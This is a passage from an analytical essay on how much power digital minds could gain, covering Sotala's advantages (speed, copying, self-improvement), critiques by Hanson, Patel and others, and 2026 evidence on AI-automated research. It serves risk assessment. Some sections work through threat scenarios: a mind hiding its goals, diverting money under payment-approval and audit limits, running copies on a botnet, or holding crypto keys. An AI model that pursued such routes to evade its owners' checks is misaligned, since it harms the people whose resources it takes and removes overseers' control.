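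The inputs usually interact, which may make it impossible to say how much of a result is due to intelligence. In the coin game, noticing that the coins are biased raises a player's winnings at each table from 18 to 81 cents a round, so the insight adds 63 cents a round for a player with one table and $63 for a player with a hundred. If a player with one table gains both the insight and 99 more tables, winnings rise from 18 cents to $81 a round, and we can credit the insight with either 63 cents or $63 of the gain, depending on which change we count first.

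We could instead measure each input by how many times it multiplies the takings. The insight multiplies them by 4.5 and the extra tables multiply them by 100, whichever is added first. But this works only because neither factor in this game depends on the other input. If the casino threw out anyone who won at more than ten tables, the factor for the extra tables would depend on whether the player had noticed the bias.

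The example also shows why it is risky to estimate intelligence and resources separately and then add them up. A digital mind that is slightly better than people at investing might gain little from that skill with a thousand dollars but a lot with a billion.

Hanson pointed out that it is hard even to study how people's output varies with IQ, though researchers have long done so. Applying the method to arbitrary systems would also require deciding how to group very different tasks and inputs, and which of a system's features count as its intelligence.

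### When the inputs change

Hanson's approach divides a small change in output by a small change in a resource. Yudkowsky asked whether this was much less naive than his own approach, which also uses division. The search example suggests that it is much less naive, at least when we know the inputs and the agent keeps using the same method. But a creative agent may change its method, which can change which inputs matter.

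Suppose an observer finds that a laboratory's output of new drugs depends on its chemists and its supply of test animals. An AI in the laboratory then learns to predict a drug's effects without animal tests. According to the old production function, cutting off the supply of animals would stop the AI, but now the shortage would hardly slow it down. Yudkowsky made the same point about money: an AI, or a whole economy, might replace money with something else, and a function with dollars as an input would no longer describe its behavior. He also wanted a definition of intelligence that allows for shortcuts, because a real conflict, unlike chess, has no rules to prevent the equivalent of taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand.

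Yudkowsky also saw a problem in valuing inputs and outputs. Dividing output by input works for interchangeable things, such as dollars or computing cycles, but not for ideas. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. If someone draws on a thousand memories to write one essay, it is unclear how much they have used or produced. Economists use market prices to get around this, but he replied that this leaves the valuation to hedge funds, and "A society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations." Market prices also can't be used to measure the intelligence of an entire economy, because the economy sets them.

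Looking at how a mind values its own resources doesn't help much in separating its intelligence from those resources. If a mind would rather have two more processors than one more unit of memory, memory may really be less useful to it, or the mind may be bad at using it. An observer can work out what each resource is worth to the mind by assuming that it allocates them well, but this assumes part of what the observer is trying to measure.

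Yudkowsky's fallback was to rank minds without giving them numbers. One mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. He ranked human engineers above natural selection by this standard, because he thought engineers given natural selection's 3.85 billion years and roughly 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce things far superior to anything in biology.

Such a ranking can leave some pairs of minds unranked. A commenter noted that some minds may use extra resources while others can't, and wondered whether a human with ten times the memory would think better or just be overwhelmed. If one program does better on a laptop and another does better in a data center, neither is better at every level of resources. Someone assessing a digital mind should therefore compare it with people at the level of resources the mind is likely to have. Tests that give a mind few resources may greatly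 underestimate it if it can make good use of more.

### Why Sotala counts the total

Sotala is asking what digital minds could do to the world, so he does not divide optimization power by the resources used. Suppose one program reaches 20 bits on a single computer and another reaches 40 bits on a thousand computers. The first gets 500 times as many bits per computer, but the second can hit a target about a million times smaller. An engineer deciding which program to develop further may care about efficiency, but people whose interests conflict with the programs' goals have more to fear from the second.

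Yudkowsky also relies on total optimization power when discussing danger. *Optimization* argues that the notion of a "powerful optimization process" is enough to discuss an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If an AI wipes out humanity, it makes no difference whether it was "really intelligent". An AI that can barely influence the future can do little harm or good, however elegant its design. Neither point depends on how much hardware the AI uses.

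An assessor who measures a digital mind's total optimization power still needs to know what contributes to it, because the parts can change separately. Two digital minds might have equal optimization power today, one because its owner has given it a large data center and the other because it is unusually good at planning. Switching off the data center would weaken the first far more. If both had access to the same data center, the better planner would have more optimization power.

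### How to count allies

Allies are harder to count than money because they have goals of their own. We should count an ally only to the extent that its actions serve the agent's goal.

The number of allies a digital mind has can depend on its goal. Suppose a digital mind runs a company with 100 human employees, who each work 40 hours a week but spend ten of those hours on things that don't help the company. If the mind wants to make the company profitable, its employees give it 3,000 hours of useful work a week. If it instead wants to secretly divert the company's money to buy computing hardware, and only five employees are willing to help, it can count on at most 150 hours a week, and some of the other 95 employees may call the police.

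This matters for Sotala's argument, which is about digital minds whose goals are very different from ours. Much of the help people give such a mind may depend on their belief that it serves their interests. The mind may be able to keep that help by hiding its goals, but then it has to avoid actions that would reveal them. An estimate of its power should therefore specify what it is trying to do and what its helpers know.

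Counting the same power twice would also be a mistake. The mind in the example can get 3,000 hours of useful work done through its employees. If we add the employees' own 3,000 hours, we get 6,000, although only 3,000 hours of work are done. The mind and an employee who wants the company to succeed can each truthfully call the other an ally, but when we add up the power of a group, we should count each hour of work only once. Similarly, when we compare digital minds with humanity, the work that people do for a digital mind should count on its side and not on humanity's as well.

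It is also hard to separate an optimizer's own power from the contributions of people in the past. A commenter on *Optimization* wrote that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but on a desert island he could build only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle. He doubted that the builder of a car should be called a powerful optimizer when so much depended on the society around him. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of optimization "processes". Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, though much of the effort comes at the end.

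Isaac Newton's work increases what a digital mind can do, but it does the same for the people who might oppose it, so it gives neither side an advantage. It would therefore be misleading here to count Newton as an ally of everyone who uses his laws. A discovery that only the digital mind knows about, however, does give it an advantage.

We can count copies of a digital mind either as allies or as parts of one agent, as long as we count them only once. It may be hard to say which description fits better. In *What I've been thinking about this weekend* (2026), the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel suggests that copies working in different jobs could pool what they learn, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Copies that share their knowledge might still pursue different goals, in which case the rule for allies applies to them too.

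### Patel's objection

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) is the best-known recent version of Hanson's complaint. Patel describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concluded that he had defined power rather than intelligence, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

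Patel considers defining intelligence more narrowly, as something like skill with abstract concepts. But the most powerful people are not the best at that either. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes, and he suspects that extreme power may be less related to this kind of intelligence than to height. In his view, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people see the government that gives him his authority as legitimate. Patel thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us about this, because people designed them to reward strategic reasoning.

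Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals but strongly correlated with outcomes among nations. That correlation is weak evidence that intelligence makes nations successful, since richer countries can afford better schools and nutrition, which can raise IQ scores. Trevithick's case is more useful here because his intelligence added a great deal to other people's power and little to his own. The same could happen to an AI whose owners keep what it produces.

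Patel's example of Stalin is a good objection to his own definition but a weaker one to Legg and Hutter's. Stalin could achieve his goals in many domains, including industry, war and the arts, but only in one environment, where he controlled the Soviet state. In most of the environments that Legg and Hutter's formula covers, he would have no state to command, and his score would depend on his own abilities. Patel's conclusion is harder to avoid if their wording is interpreted as the ability to achieve goals "all things considered", as the Center on Long-Term Risk does.

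In Sotala's terms, Stalin had enormous optimization power, mostly because of his allies and resources, and this implies nothing about how intelligent he was. A concept meant to identify danger should apply to Stalin regardless of his intelligence, since he was very dangerous.

#### Replies to Patel

Readers on Patel's blog argued that he had underestimated how much intelligence contributes to power. One asked whether Trump would be more effective with ten more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. This is Hanson's question about how output changes when one input changes. The same reader pointed out that intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, because charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power also matter.

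The reader's point is statistically correct. Suppose intelligence and power both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3. Someone five standard deviations above average in power, a level that about one person in 3.5 million reaches, would have an expected intelligence only 1.5 standard deviations above average. About one person in 15 is more intelligent than that. We should therefore expect few great physicists among heads of state even if intelligence helps people gain power.

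Human examples are also a weak basis for predicting what happens far outside the human range. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* notes that all our data on the market value of IQ come from differences among humans, and asks how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. Even if small differences in intelligence matter less than a job title, a large enough one may determine who can hold the job at all. We have no data on minds far above the human range, though, so this gives us reason to doubt Patel's extrapolation but little reason to be confident in the opposite one.

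In a longer reply to a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argued that humans gain power by bringing together people with different abilities, and that social dynamics determine who ends up in charge. The commenter added that an AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skills, and that thousands of copies of it could cooperate. If so, digital minds could do without some of the human trust that Patel considers essential. But this assumes that the copies would share a goal and have access to the physical world, and they would need people's trust most when getting that access.

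Patel accepts that AI could become powerful, and says a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he argues that companies are currently making AI smarter by training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that getting better at those tasks is not strongly correlated with power. He expects that "automated firms will outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways", rather than that a single AI will outthink everyone. He also expects fast progress. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes his later prediction that by 2030 AIs will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

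If automated firms outcompeted everyone else, the digital minds running them could have more optimization power than humanity as a group, which is all Sotala's condition requires. Patel's objection is therefore an argument against one way of meeting that condition, in which a brilliant AI gains power by scheming, but his own forecast describes another way of meeting it.

### Capability and power

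Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) also separates an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. The two computer scientists compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as something like a separate species. They argue that a system that does better on tests gains power only if people and institutions also put it to use and give it access.

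In an interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he sees "so many bottlenecks" between rising capability and large effects, good or bad, that he expects those effects to take decades rather than months or years. He believes AI will be transformative and that people have a lot of say in how.

His argument is strongest for AI that organizations adopt openly, since a hospital or a bank has to change how it works before it can use a new system. It is weaker for an AI that acts without permission, which would not have to wait for anyone to reorganize, though it would still need hardware and might meet resistance. Sotala's claim also has no deadline, so a delay of decades would not count against it.

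Some defenders of the view that AI is dangerous argue that AI will become more capable than people without showing that it would also become more powerful. The psychologist Steven Pinker complained that pessimists treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that can be extrapolated from animals through humans to superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will surpass humans. This is a reasonable defense of the claim that intelligence comes in degrees, but it doesn't show that an AI at the top of the scale could overrule people.

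The philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison with gorillas has the same gap. In a 2015 radio interview, he attributed humans' power over other animals to intelligence and inferred that machines more intelligent than us could be very powerful relative to us. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects that the comparison portrays humans as helpless without identifying the capacities that would make them so. Anyone making the argument has to explain what a machine could accomplish and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. Humans have power over gorillas largely because they cooperate and inherit tools, and one person alone in a forest with a gorilla has little power over it.

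These criticisms are good reasons to distinguish "optimization power" from "intelligence", as Sotala does. They don't refute his conditional, because it assumes minds that already have the power. But the broad concept makes part of the conditional close to true by definition. If optimization power includes everything that helps an agent get its way against opposition, then minds with more of it than humanity would usually win a conflict with humanity. A critic can accept that and still deny that digital minds will ever have so much. No intelligence test could settle that question, because the answer depends on how much money, hardware and cooperation they could get, and on what their speed and numbers would let them do with those resources.

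## Estimating what speed, copying and self-improvement add

Unlike a brain, software can move to better hardware, run in many copies and be edited. Most of the advantages on Sotala's list follow from this. How much each adds depends on conditions he left open in 2012, several of which we can now check.

### Speed

A mind on faster processors can do more thinking in the same time. Sotala points out that a mind running 10 percent faster gains more than a month (36.5 days) of extra thinking a year. He concludes that it would outcompete any other mind with the same skills and resources. The extra time matters most when two minds compete for the same prize, such as a patent. In a blind search, 10 percent more tries add only 0.14 bits of optimization power.

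The lead also depends on how much of the total time is spent thinking. Suppose a drug project takes one month of thinking and eleven months of animal tests. A mind that thinks 10 percent faster finishes less than three days earlier, and one that thinks a thousand times faster finishes about a month earlier.

Sotala also discusses a "speed explosion", in which digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them and design the next ones sooner. If the first design takes two years and each new generation doubles the researchers' speed, the designs take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the total never reaches four years. But if building each generation also takes six months, ten generations take about nine years, and each later one still takes at least six months. Sotala names physical construction as one of the bottlenecks that could stop the process.

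### Parallel hardware

Computers have recently gained power mostly by adding processors that work side by side, which doesn't always make a program faster. Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper by the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, gives the gain:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here n is the number of processors and f is the share of the work that they can do in parallel. If f is 95 percent and n is 1,000, the speedup is 1/(0.05 + 0.00095), or about 20. Using 10,000 processors would hardly help, because the other 5 percent of the work takes as long as before and keeps the speedup below 20. If the mind could reorganize the task so that 99 percent of it could be done in parallel, 1,000 processors would finish it 91 times as fast as one processor would.

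Extra processors can still let a mind do more in the same time. Suppose a task has five minutes of work that can't be split up and 95 minutes of data processing that can. With 1,000 processors, a mind could process a thousand times as much data in the same 100 minutes. Sotala suggests that a digital mind could use this capacity somewhat like a larger working memory, following more trains of thought and weighing more considerations at once. He cites correlations between brain size and intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. These give his suggestion some support, but we can't infer from them how much a mind would gain from a thousandfold increase in processing power.

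In 2026 a person often does the indivisible part of the work. The AI company Anthropic found that once its Claude models wrote most of its code, human review became the constraint. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* covers an Anthropic study which found that the company's AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with some independence) spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. If the waiting stayed the same, infinitely fast agents would finish a session only 1.25 times as fast.

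Employees partly get around the human delay by running several agents at once. By August 2026, the agents they directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. A company could work much faster by letting agents act without approval, but it would lose the chance to stop them. The human delay therefore does little to limit the speed of a digital mind if its owners are in a hurry.

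### Copying

Raising a person who can do skilled work takes two or three decades, and Sotala quotes a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for the first 18 years in the United States. Copying a digital mind is quick and costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it. The number of copies therefore depends on how much hardware the mind can get and how much each copy needs.

Sotala estimated that a mind willing to break into other people's computers could run about 12,000 copies of itself. His calculation has four inputs:

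1. The mind controls 350,000 machines, the highest estimate he found for a botnet, which is a network of computers that attackers have taken over.
2. Each machine performs about 3.4 billion operations per second. This is the average for Folding@home, a project in which 290,000 volunteers' computers together reached about 10¹⁵.
3. Personal computers become a hundred times as powerful as they were in 2012.
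4. One mind needs 10¹³ operations per second.

The result is 350,000 × 3.4 billion × 100 ÷ 10¹³, or about 12,000.

The botnet could be much smaller, since another study that Sotala cites found that botnets rarely exceed a few thousand effective machines. With 3,500 machines the answer falls to 120 copies. But the fourth input matters far more. For an AGI, Sotala quotes 10¹¹ operations per second from the roboticist Hans Moravec and 10¹⁴ from Bostrom. For an upload, he quotes a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ from Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. With the other inputs unchanged, these estimates give:

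| Operations per second for one mind | Estimate | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | Moravec, AGI | 1.2 million |
| 10¹³ | Sotala's assumption | 12,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | Bostrom, AGI | 1,200 |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom, upload (low) | 0.12 |
| 10²⁵ | Sandberg and Bostrom, upload (high) | 0.00000001 |

On the low estimate for uploads, the whole botnet could run a single upload at about an eighth of human speed. Estimates of what the same network could support therefore range from a large number of AGIs to less than one upload at human speed.

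#### The calculation with rented hardware

A mind with money, or with an owner who has money, can now rent chips instead of using a botnet. To illustrate with round figures, suppose an AI chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and rents for $3 an hour. If a mind needs 10¹³ operations per second, one chip can run 100 copies. Twelve thousand copies then need 120 chips and cost about $3.2 million a year, or $260 per copy.

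Spending on today's agents suggests a much higher cost. A chart reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2026)) shows the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rising to roughly $600 a day by late August. If OpenAI's researchers keep agents as busy as Anthropic's employees do, that buys 48 hours of agents' work per eight-hour day, or $12.50 for each hour an agent works. Running 12,000 agents around the clock would then cost about $1.3 billion a year, some 400 times the first estimate.

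The $12.50 combines figures from two companies and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But the two estimates differ by more than that, and the difference comes from the cost of running one mind, which was also the most important input in 2012. Anyone estimating how many copies a particular AI could make should therefore try to learn its running cost before considering the size of botnets.

According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. That is already more than the 12,000 copies Sotala imagined, but these agents are much less self-sufficient than those copies, so they are less powerful than their number suggests.

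Copies also add less when part of a task can't be divided among them. If 95 percent of a task can be divided, then by Amdahl's law 12,000 copies finish it only about 20 times as fast as one copy would. If they work on 12,000 separate tasks instead, they get 12,000 times as much done as one copy would. Both figures assume that the copies cooperate.

Copying part of a mind could also be useful. Every human surgeon has to be trained, but Sotala suggests that if digital minds can store a skill as a separate module, one mind could master it and pass it to all the others.

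### Self-improvement

A digital mind that can edit its own program may be able to make itself more capable, for example by finding better algorithms. Sotala cites a production planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000, so algorithms alone roughly doubled performance every year.

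Another way to improve a mind is to add specialized faculties. People see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light because the visual system picks out what stays the same. Yudkowsky has suggested a "codic cortex" that would perceive code in a similar way, recognizing when two very different-looking programs do the same thing.

A mind could also change its motivation. An operator could save a copy of an upload when it was rested and keen to work, and return to that copy whenever the running one got tired. But a mind that edits its own motives may damage itself. It might "wirehead", which means changing itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. It might then no longer want to repair the fault. Sotala suggests that a mind could guard against bad changes by testing each change on thousands or millions of copies and deleting the copies that did worse.

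#### Whether improvements lead to further improvements

Recursive self-improvement occurs when an improvement to a mind makes it better at finding the next one. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the possibilities with a nuclear reactor, in which neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k.

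For a mind, we can take k to be the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, an initial gain of 10 points leads to 5 more, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. If k is 0.9, the total is 100. If k is above 1, each round is larger than the one before, and the gains continue until something lowers k.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI's efforts to improve itself might "fizzle", because many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, as blind search does. He also gives an argument against this, which is that human ancestors did not need ten times as much evolution for each new advance in intelligence. He admits that this account of evolution is "incredibly oversimplified", so it is weak evidence about what engineers or AIs would find.

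The length of a round matters as much as k. In the first human-made reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged with a delay, and without the delay it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. An AI that can improve only by waiting for new chip factories resembles the slow reactor, while one that can rewrite its code in an hour might give people much less time to respond.

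#### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expresses the speed of improvement as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "optimization power" here in a different sense from Sotala, to mean the design effort, weighted by quality, that people and machines put into making the system more intelligent. A weak program that a thousand good engineers are working on has a lot of optimization power in Bostrom's sense but very little in Sotala's. To avoid confusion, we can call Bostrom's quantity "design effort".

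Recalcitrance is the effort that each unit of improvement takes. If a team supplies 12 units of effort a year and each point of intelligence takes 3 units, the system gains 4 points a year.

Suppose the system does all the design work, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence grows by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, growth slows down even though the system keeps getting smarter. Fully automating AI research would therefore not guarantee an intelligence explosion.

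*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In its model, a system can enter the self-amplifying regime before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be fast without being self-amplifying. A steep graph of recent AI capabilities therefore can't alone show which regime we are in.

#### Evidence from 2026

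Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's design effort comes from AI, on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human in the loop). In August 2026, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work (AL4), up from under 1 percent in February. At this level, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work in August was at or above AL3, the level where AI does large pieces under close direction, and none was at AL5.

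According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records of July 2026 and grouping them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. The index thus relies on Claude's judgment of its own contribution. It also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the tasks that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

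Measures of output are also hard to interpret. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* covers Anthropic's most recent figures, which show each engineer submitting about five times as many code changes as six months earlier. The researchers who produced them note that more code isn't necessarily better code.

Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, yet the company has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Both could be true, because by Amdahl's law a fourfold gain on part of the work doubles the overall speed only if that part is at least two thirds of the total. The staff may also have overestimated their gains. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its survey evidence was of little use for judging the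 level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

#### Estimating the strength of the feedback

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to calculate whether AI progress could accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing hardware. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

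- **The return to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, and it is the least certain of the three.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They estimate this at 6.5, which means that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

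The product exceeds 1 if one index point raises research effort by about 15 percent. To estimate the actual effect, the economists compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI hardly helped engineers at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, as the Anthropic survey suggests. That is 9 percent per point, which gives a product of about 0.6. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold for the product to reach 1.

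A product of 0.6 means improvements lead to further improvements, but not enough to sustain an acceleration. The 0.6 could be too high, because the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It could also be too low for the newest models, because 9 percent is an average and the effect seems to be growing. In a test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

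The result is also sensitive to the first quantity. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, counting the whole process of developing a model. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, below the estimated 9. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return is lower and the threshold higher. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The evidence is therefore too weak to show either that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun or that one is far off.

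An acceleration could also end. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. Training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other process still needs as much computing as before. Amdahl's law describes the same limit on the gains from adding processors. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The easy improvements, like the apples within easy reach, may soon be gone.

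An acceleration might also be limited to work that a computer can check quickly, such as code and mathematics. An AI that improved only at such tasks could gain optimization power by selling its work, but might still be poor at negotiating or judging whom to trust.

### Human reasoning handicaps

Sotala also thinks digital minds could gain an advantage by avoiding mistakes that people regularly make. Someone who has to guess how much a company will grow in five years may instead answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. People may also have evolved to hold beliefs that win allies rather than true ones. They also tend to interpret any mind as if it were human, which could make them bad at predicting an AI.

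The last problem may affect both sides, since an AGI might start out with a poor model of people, though it could learn. Sotala expected that an AGI might never have human biases. That is less likely for current language models, which can pick up human errors from the writing they learn from.

### How Sotala's two conditions have turned out

Sotala concluded that these advantages depend mainly on how fast hardware improves and how easily minds can be modified.

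Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, which would multiply it a hundredfold in less than four years. Hardware is still far from its physical limits. Sotala quotes a theoretical limit of 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer of ordinary matter, which is 10²⁵ times what the chip in the rental example can do.

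Sotala worried about a "hardware overhang", in which the software for digital minds arrives long after the hardware to run it, so the first ones immediately have far more computing power than they need. So far AI companies have used new hardware as they got it, which makes a large surplus less likely. But if a discovery cut the computing power each agent needs to a tenth, a company could run ten times as many agents on the hardware it already has.

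Digital minds have turned out to be easy to copy but harder to modify than Sotala hoped. He thought engineers might design an AGI to be easy to understand, and that it might even read its own design documents. Today's leading models are neural networks, whose abilities come from billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody understands in detail how those numbers produce a given skill. A model can read the code that trains it, but it can't find an inefficient step in its own reasoning and rewrite it as a programmer would.

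Sotala noted that minds of this kind could still improve through systematic trial and error, though more slowly. AI companies mostly work this way now, and their algorithms still become about three times as efficient each year. But trial and error takes a lot of computing. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing on experiments and the rest on the final training of its models. An AI improving itself this way would first need access to hardware on that scale.

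## Estimating access to money, computing hardware and allies

To estimate how much money, hardware and help a digital mind could use, an assessor has to find out how much of each it controls now, how much more it could gain, and who could take it back.

How much money a digital mind can use, like how many allies it has, depends on what it wants to do. An AI that manages $10 million for its owner can use all of it to pursue the owner's profit. If it wants to buy something the owner would forbid, it can use only the money it can move before someone notices, which an assessor can't estimate from the balance alone. Suppose a person has to approve any payment above $500, the AI can make 20 smaller payments a day without attracting attention, and an accountant checks the books every 30 days. The AI can then divert at most $300,000 between checks, or 3 percent of what it manages. With daily checks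 the limit falls to $10,000, and without the approval rule the AI could move the whole $10 million at once.

### Businesses run by AI agents

Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, tested whether an AI could make money by running a shop. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes the store as a mini-fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, take notes, chat with employees and email Andon Labs to ask for new stock. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which said it owned a vending machine, told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

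Claudius lost money, and Anthropic later recounted that employees had goaded it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. An agent that anyone can talk into a discount has less optimization power than we would estimate from its balance, because other people can take the money just by asking.

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which set its business goals and approved its strategies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80 percent, giveaways fell by half and the store became profitable, but that adding the CEO had mixed results. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the changes were all made at once, so nobody can tell how much each one helped.

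Simulations make it easier to compare models under equal conditions. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending business, and IntuitionLabs notes that some models accumulate substantial net worth over a simulated year. A high score is evidence that a model can turn a small stake into a larger one when nobody interferes. It is weaker evidence that the model could do so in a real market, where customers such as Anthropic's employees look for weaknesses and competitors may use equally good models. Anthropic has since run a third experiment, a marketplace for agents, again with real money and goods.

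These experiments measure the ability to earn money, which is only part of having access to it. Claudius decided what to order and what to charge, but it depended on Andon Labs for its stock, and Anthropic could have ended the experiment at any time. If Claudius had wanted to use its revenue to buy a server for itself, it would probably have had to ask Andon Labs to order one.

### What an AI can own

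The law generally doesn't treat an AI system as a person, so an AI can't own property. Whatever Claudius earned belonged to the people who ran the shop, even though Claudius's instructions described it as the owner.

Sotala suggests some ways around this. The law might regard an upload as the same person as before the upload and let it keep that person's property. An AGI could accumulate property for its owner or try to set up a front company. A company can own buildings, borrow money and hire people, but a human usually has to register it and sign for it, and could later keep the money or go to the police.

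An AI can also control money it does not own. Anyone who knows the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it. If an AI had the only copy of the key, the legal owner could not get the money back without the AI's help. An owner who shares a bank account with an AI can at least ask the bank to freeze it.

Revenue may also be a poor measure of what digital minds can spend on their own goals. The copyable workers in Hanson's estimate would each be poor because, as Sotala explains, people would keep making copies as long as each new one earned more than it cost to run. Wages would then fall until they barely covered the hardware. The 12,000 agents in the earlier estimate cost $12.50 an hour each, or about $1.3 billion a year together. If each earned $13 an hour, they would bring in about $1.37 billion a year but have only about $53 million left after paying for hardware. Even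 that would belong to their owner unless the law or the owner let them keep it.

### Moral and legal claims to resources

People might also give digital minds resources out of a sense of obligation. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that some digital minds could have stronger claims to resources than humans do. They call a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources a "super-beneficiary". A digital mind could be one because it needs few resources to stay alive, because it experiences more in the same amount of time, or because its designers gave it a greater capacity for pleasure. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life. Anyone who wants to do the most good with scarce energy would then have a reason to give it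 to the digital minds.

This argument requires that the minds have interests that matter morally, which many people think requires consciousness. But it doesn't require utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary principles of equal treatment would be enough to create a problem. Suppose a government pays a basic income of $12,000 a year to each of its 100 million people, at a cost of $1.2 trillion. If 900 million digital minds gain the same right and the budget stays the same, everyone gets $1,200. A person can't live on that, but a digital mind that costs $100 a year to run can save most of it. The digital minds collect 90 percent of the money without anyone treating them better than humans. If they also had a vote each, they could outvote humans on taxes and property rules.

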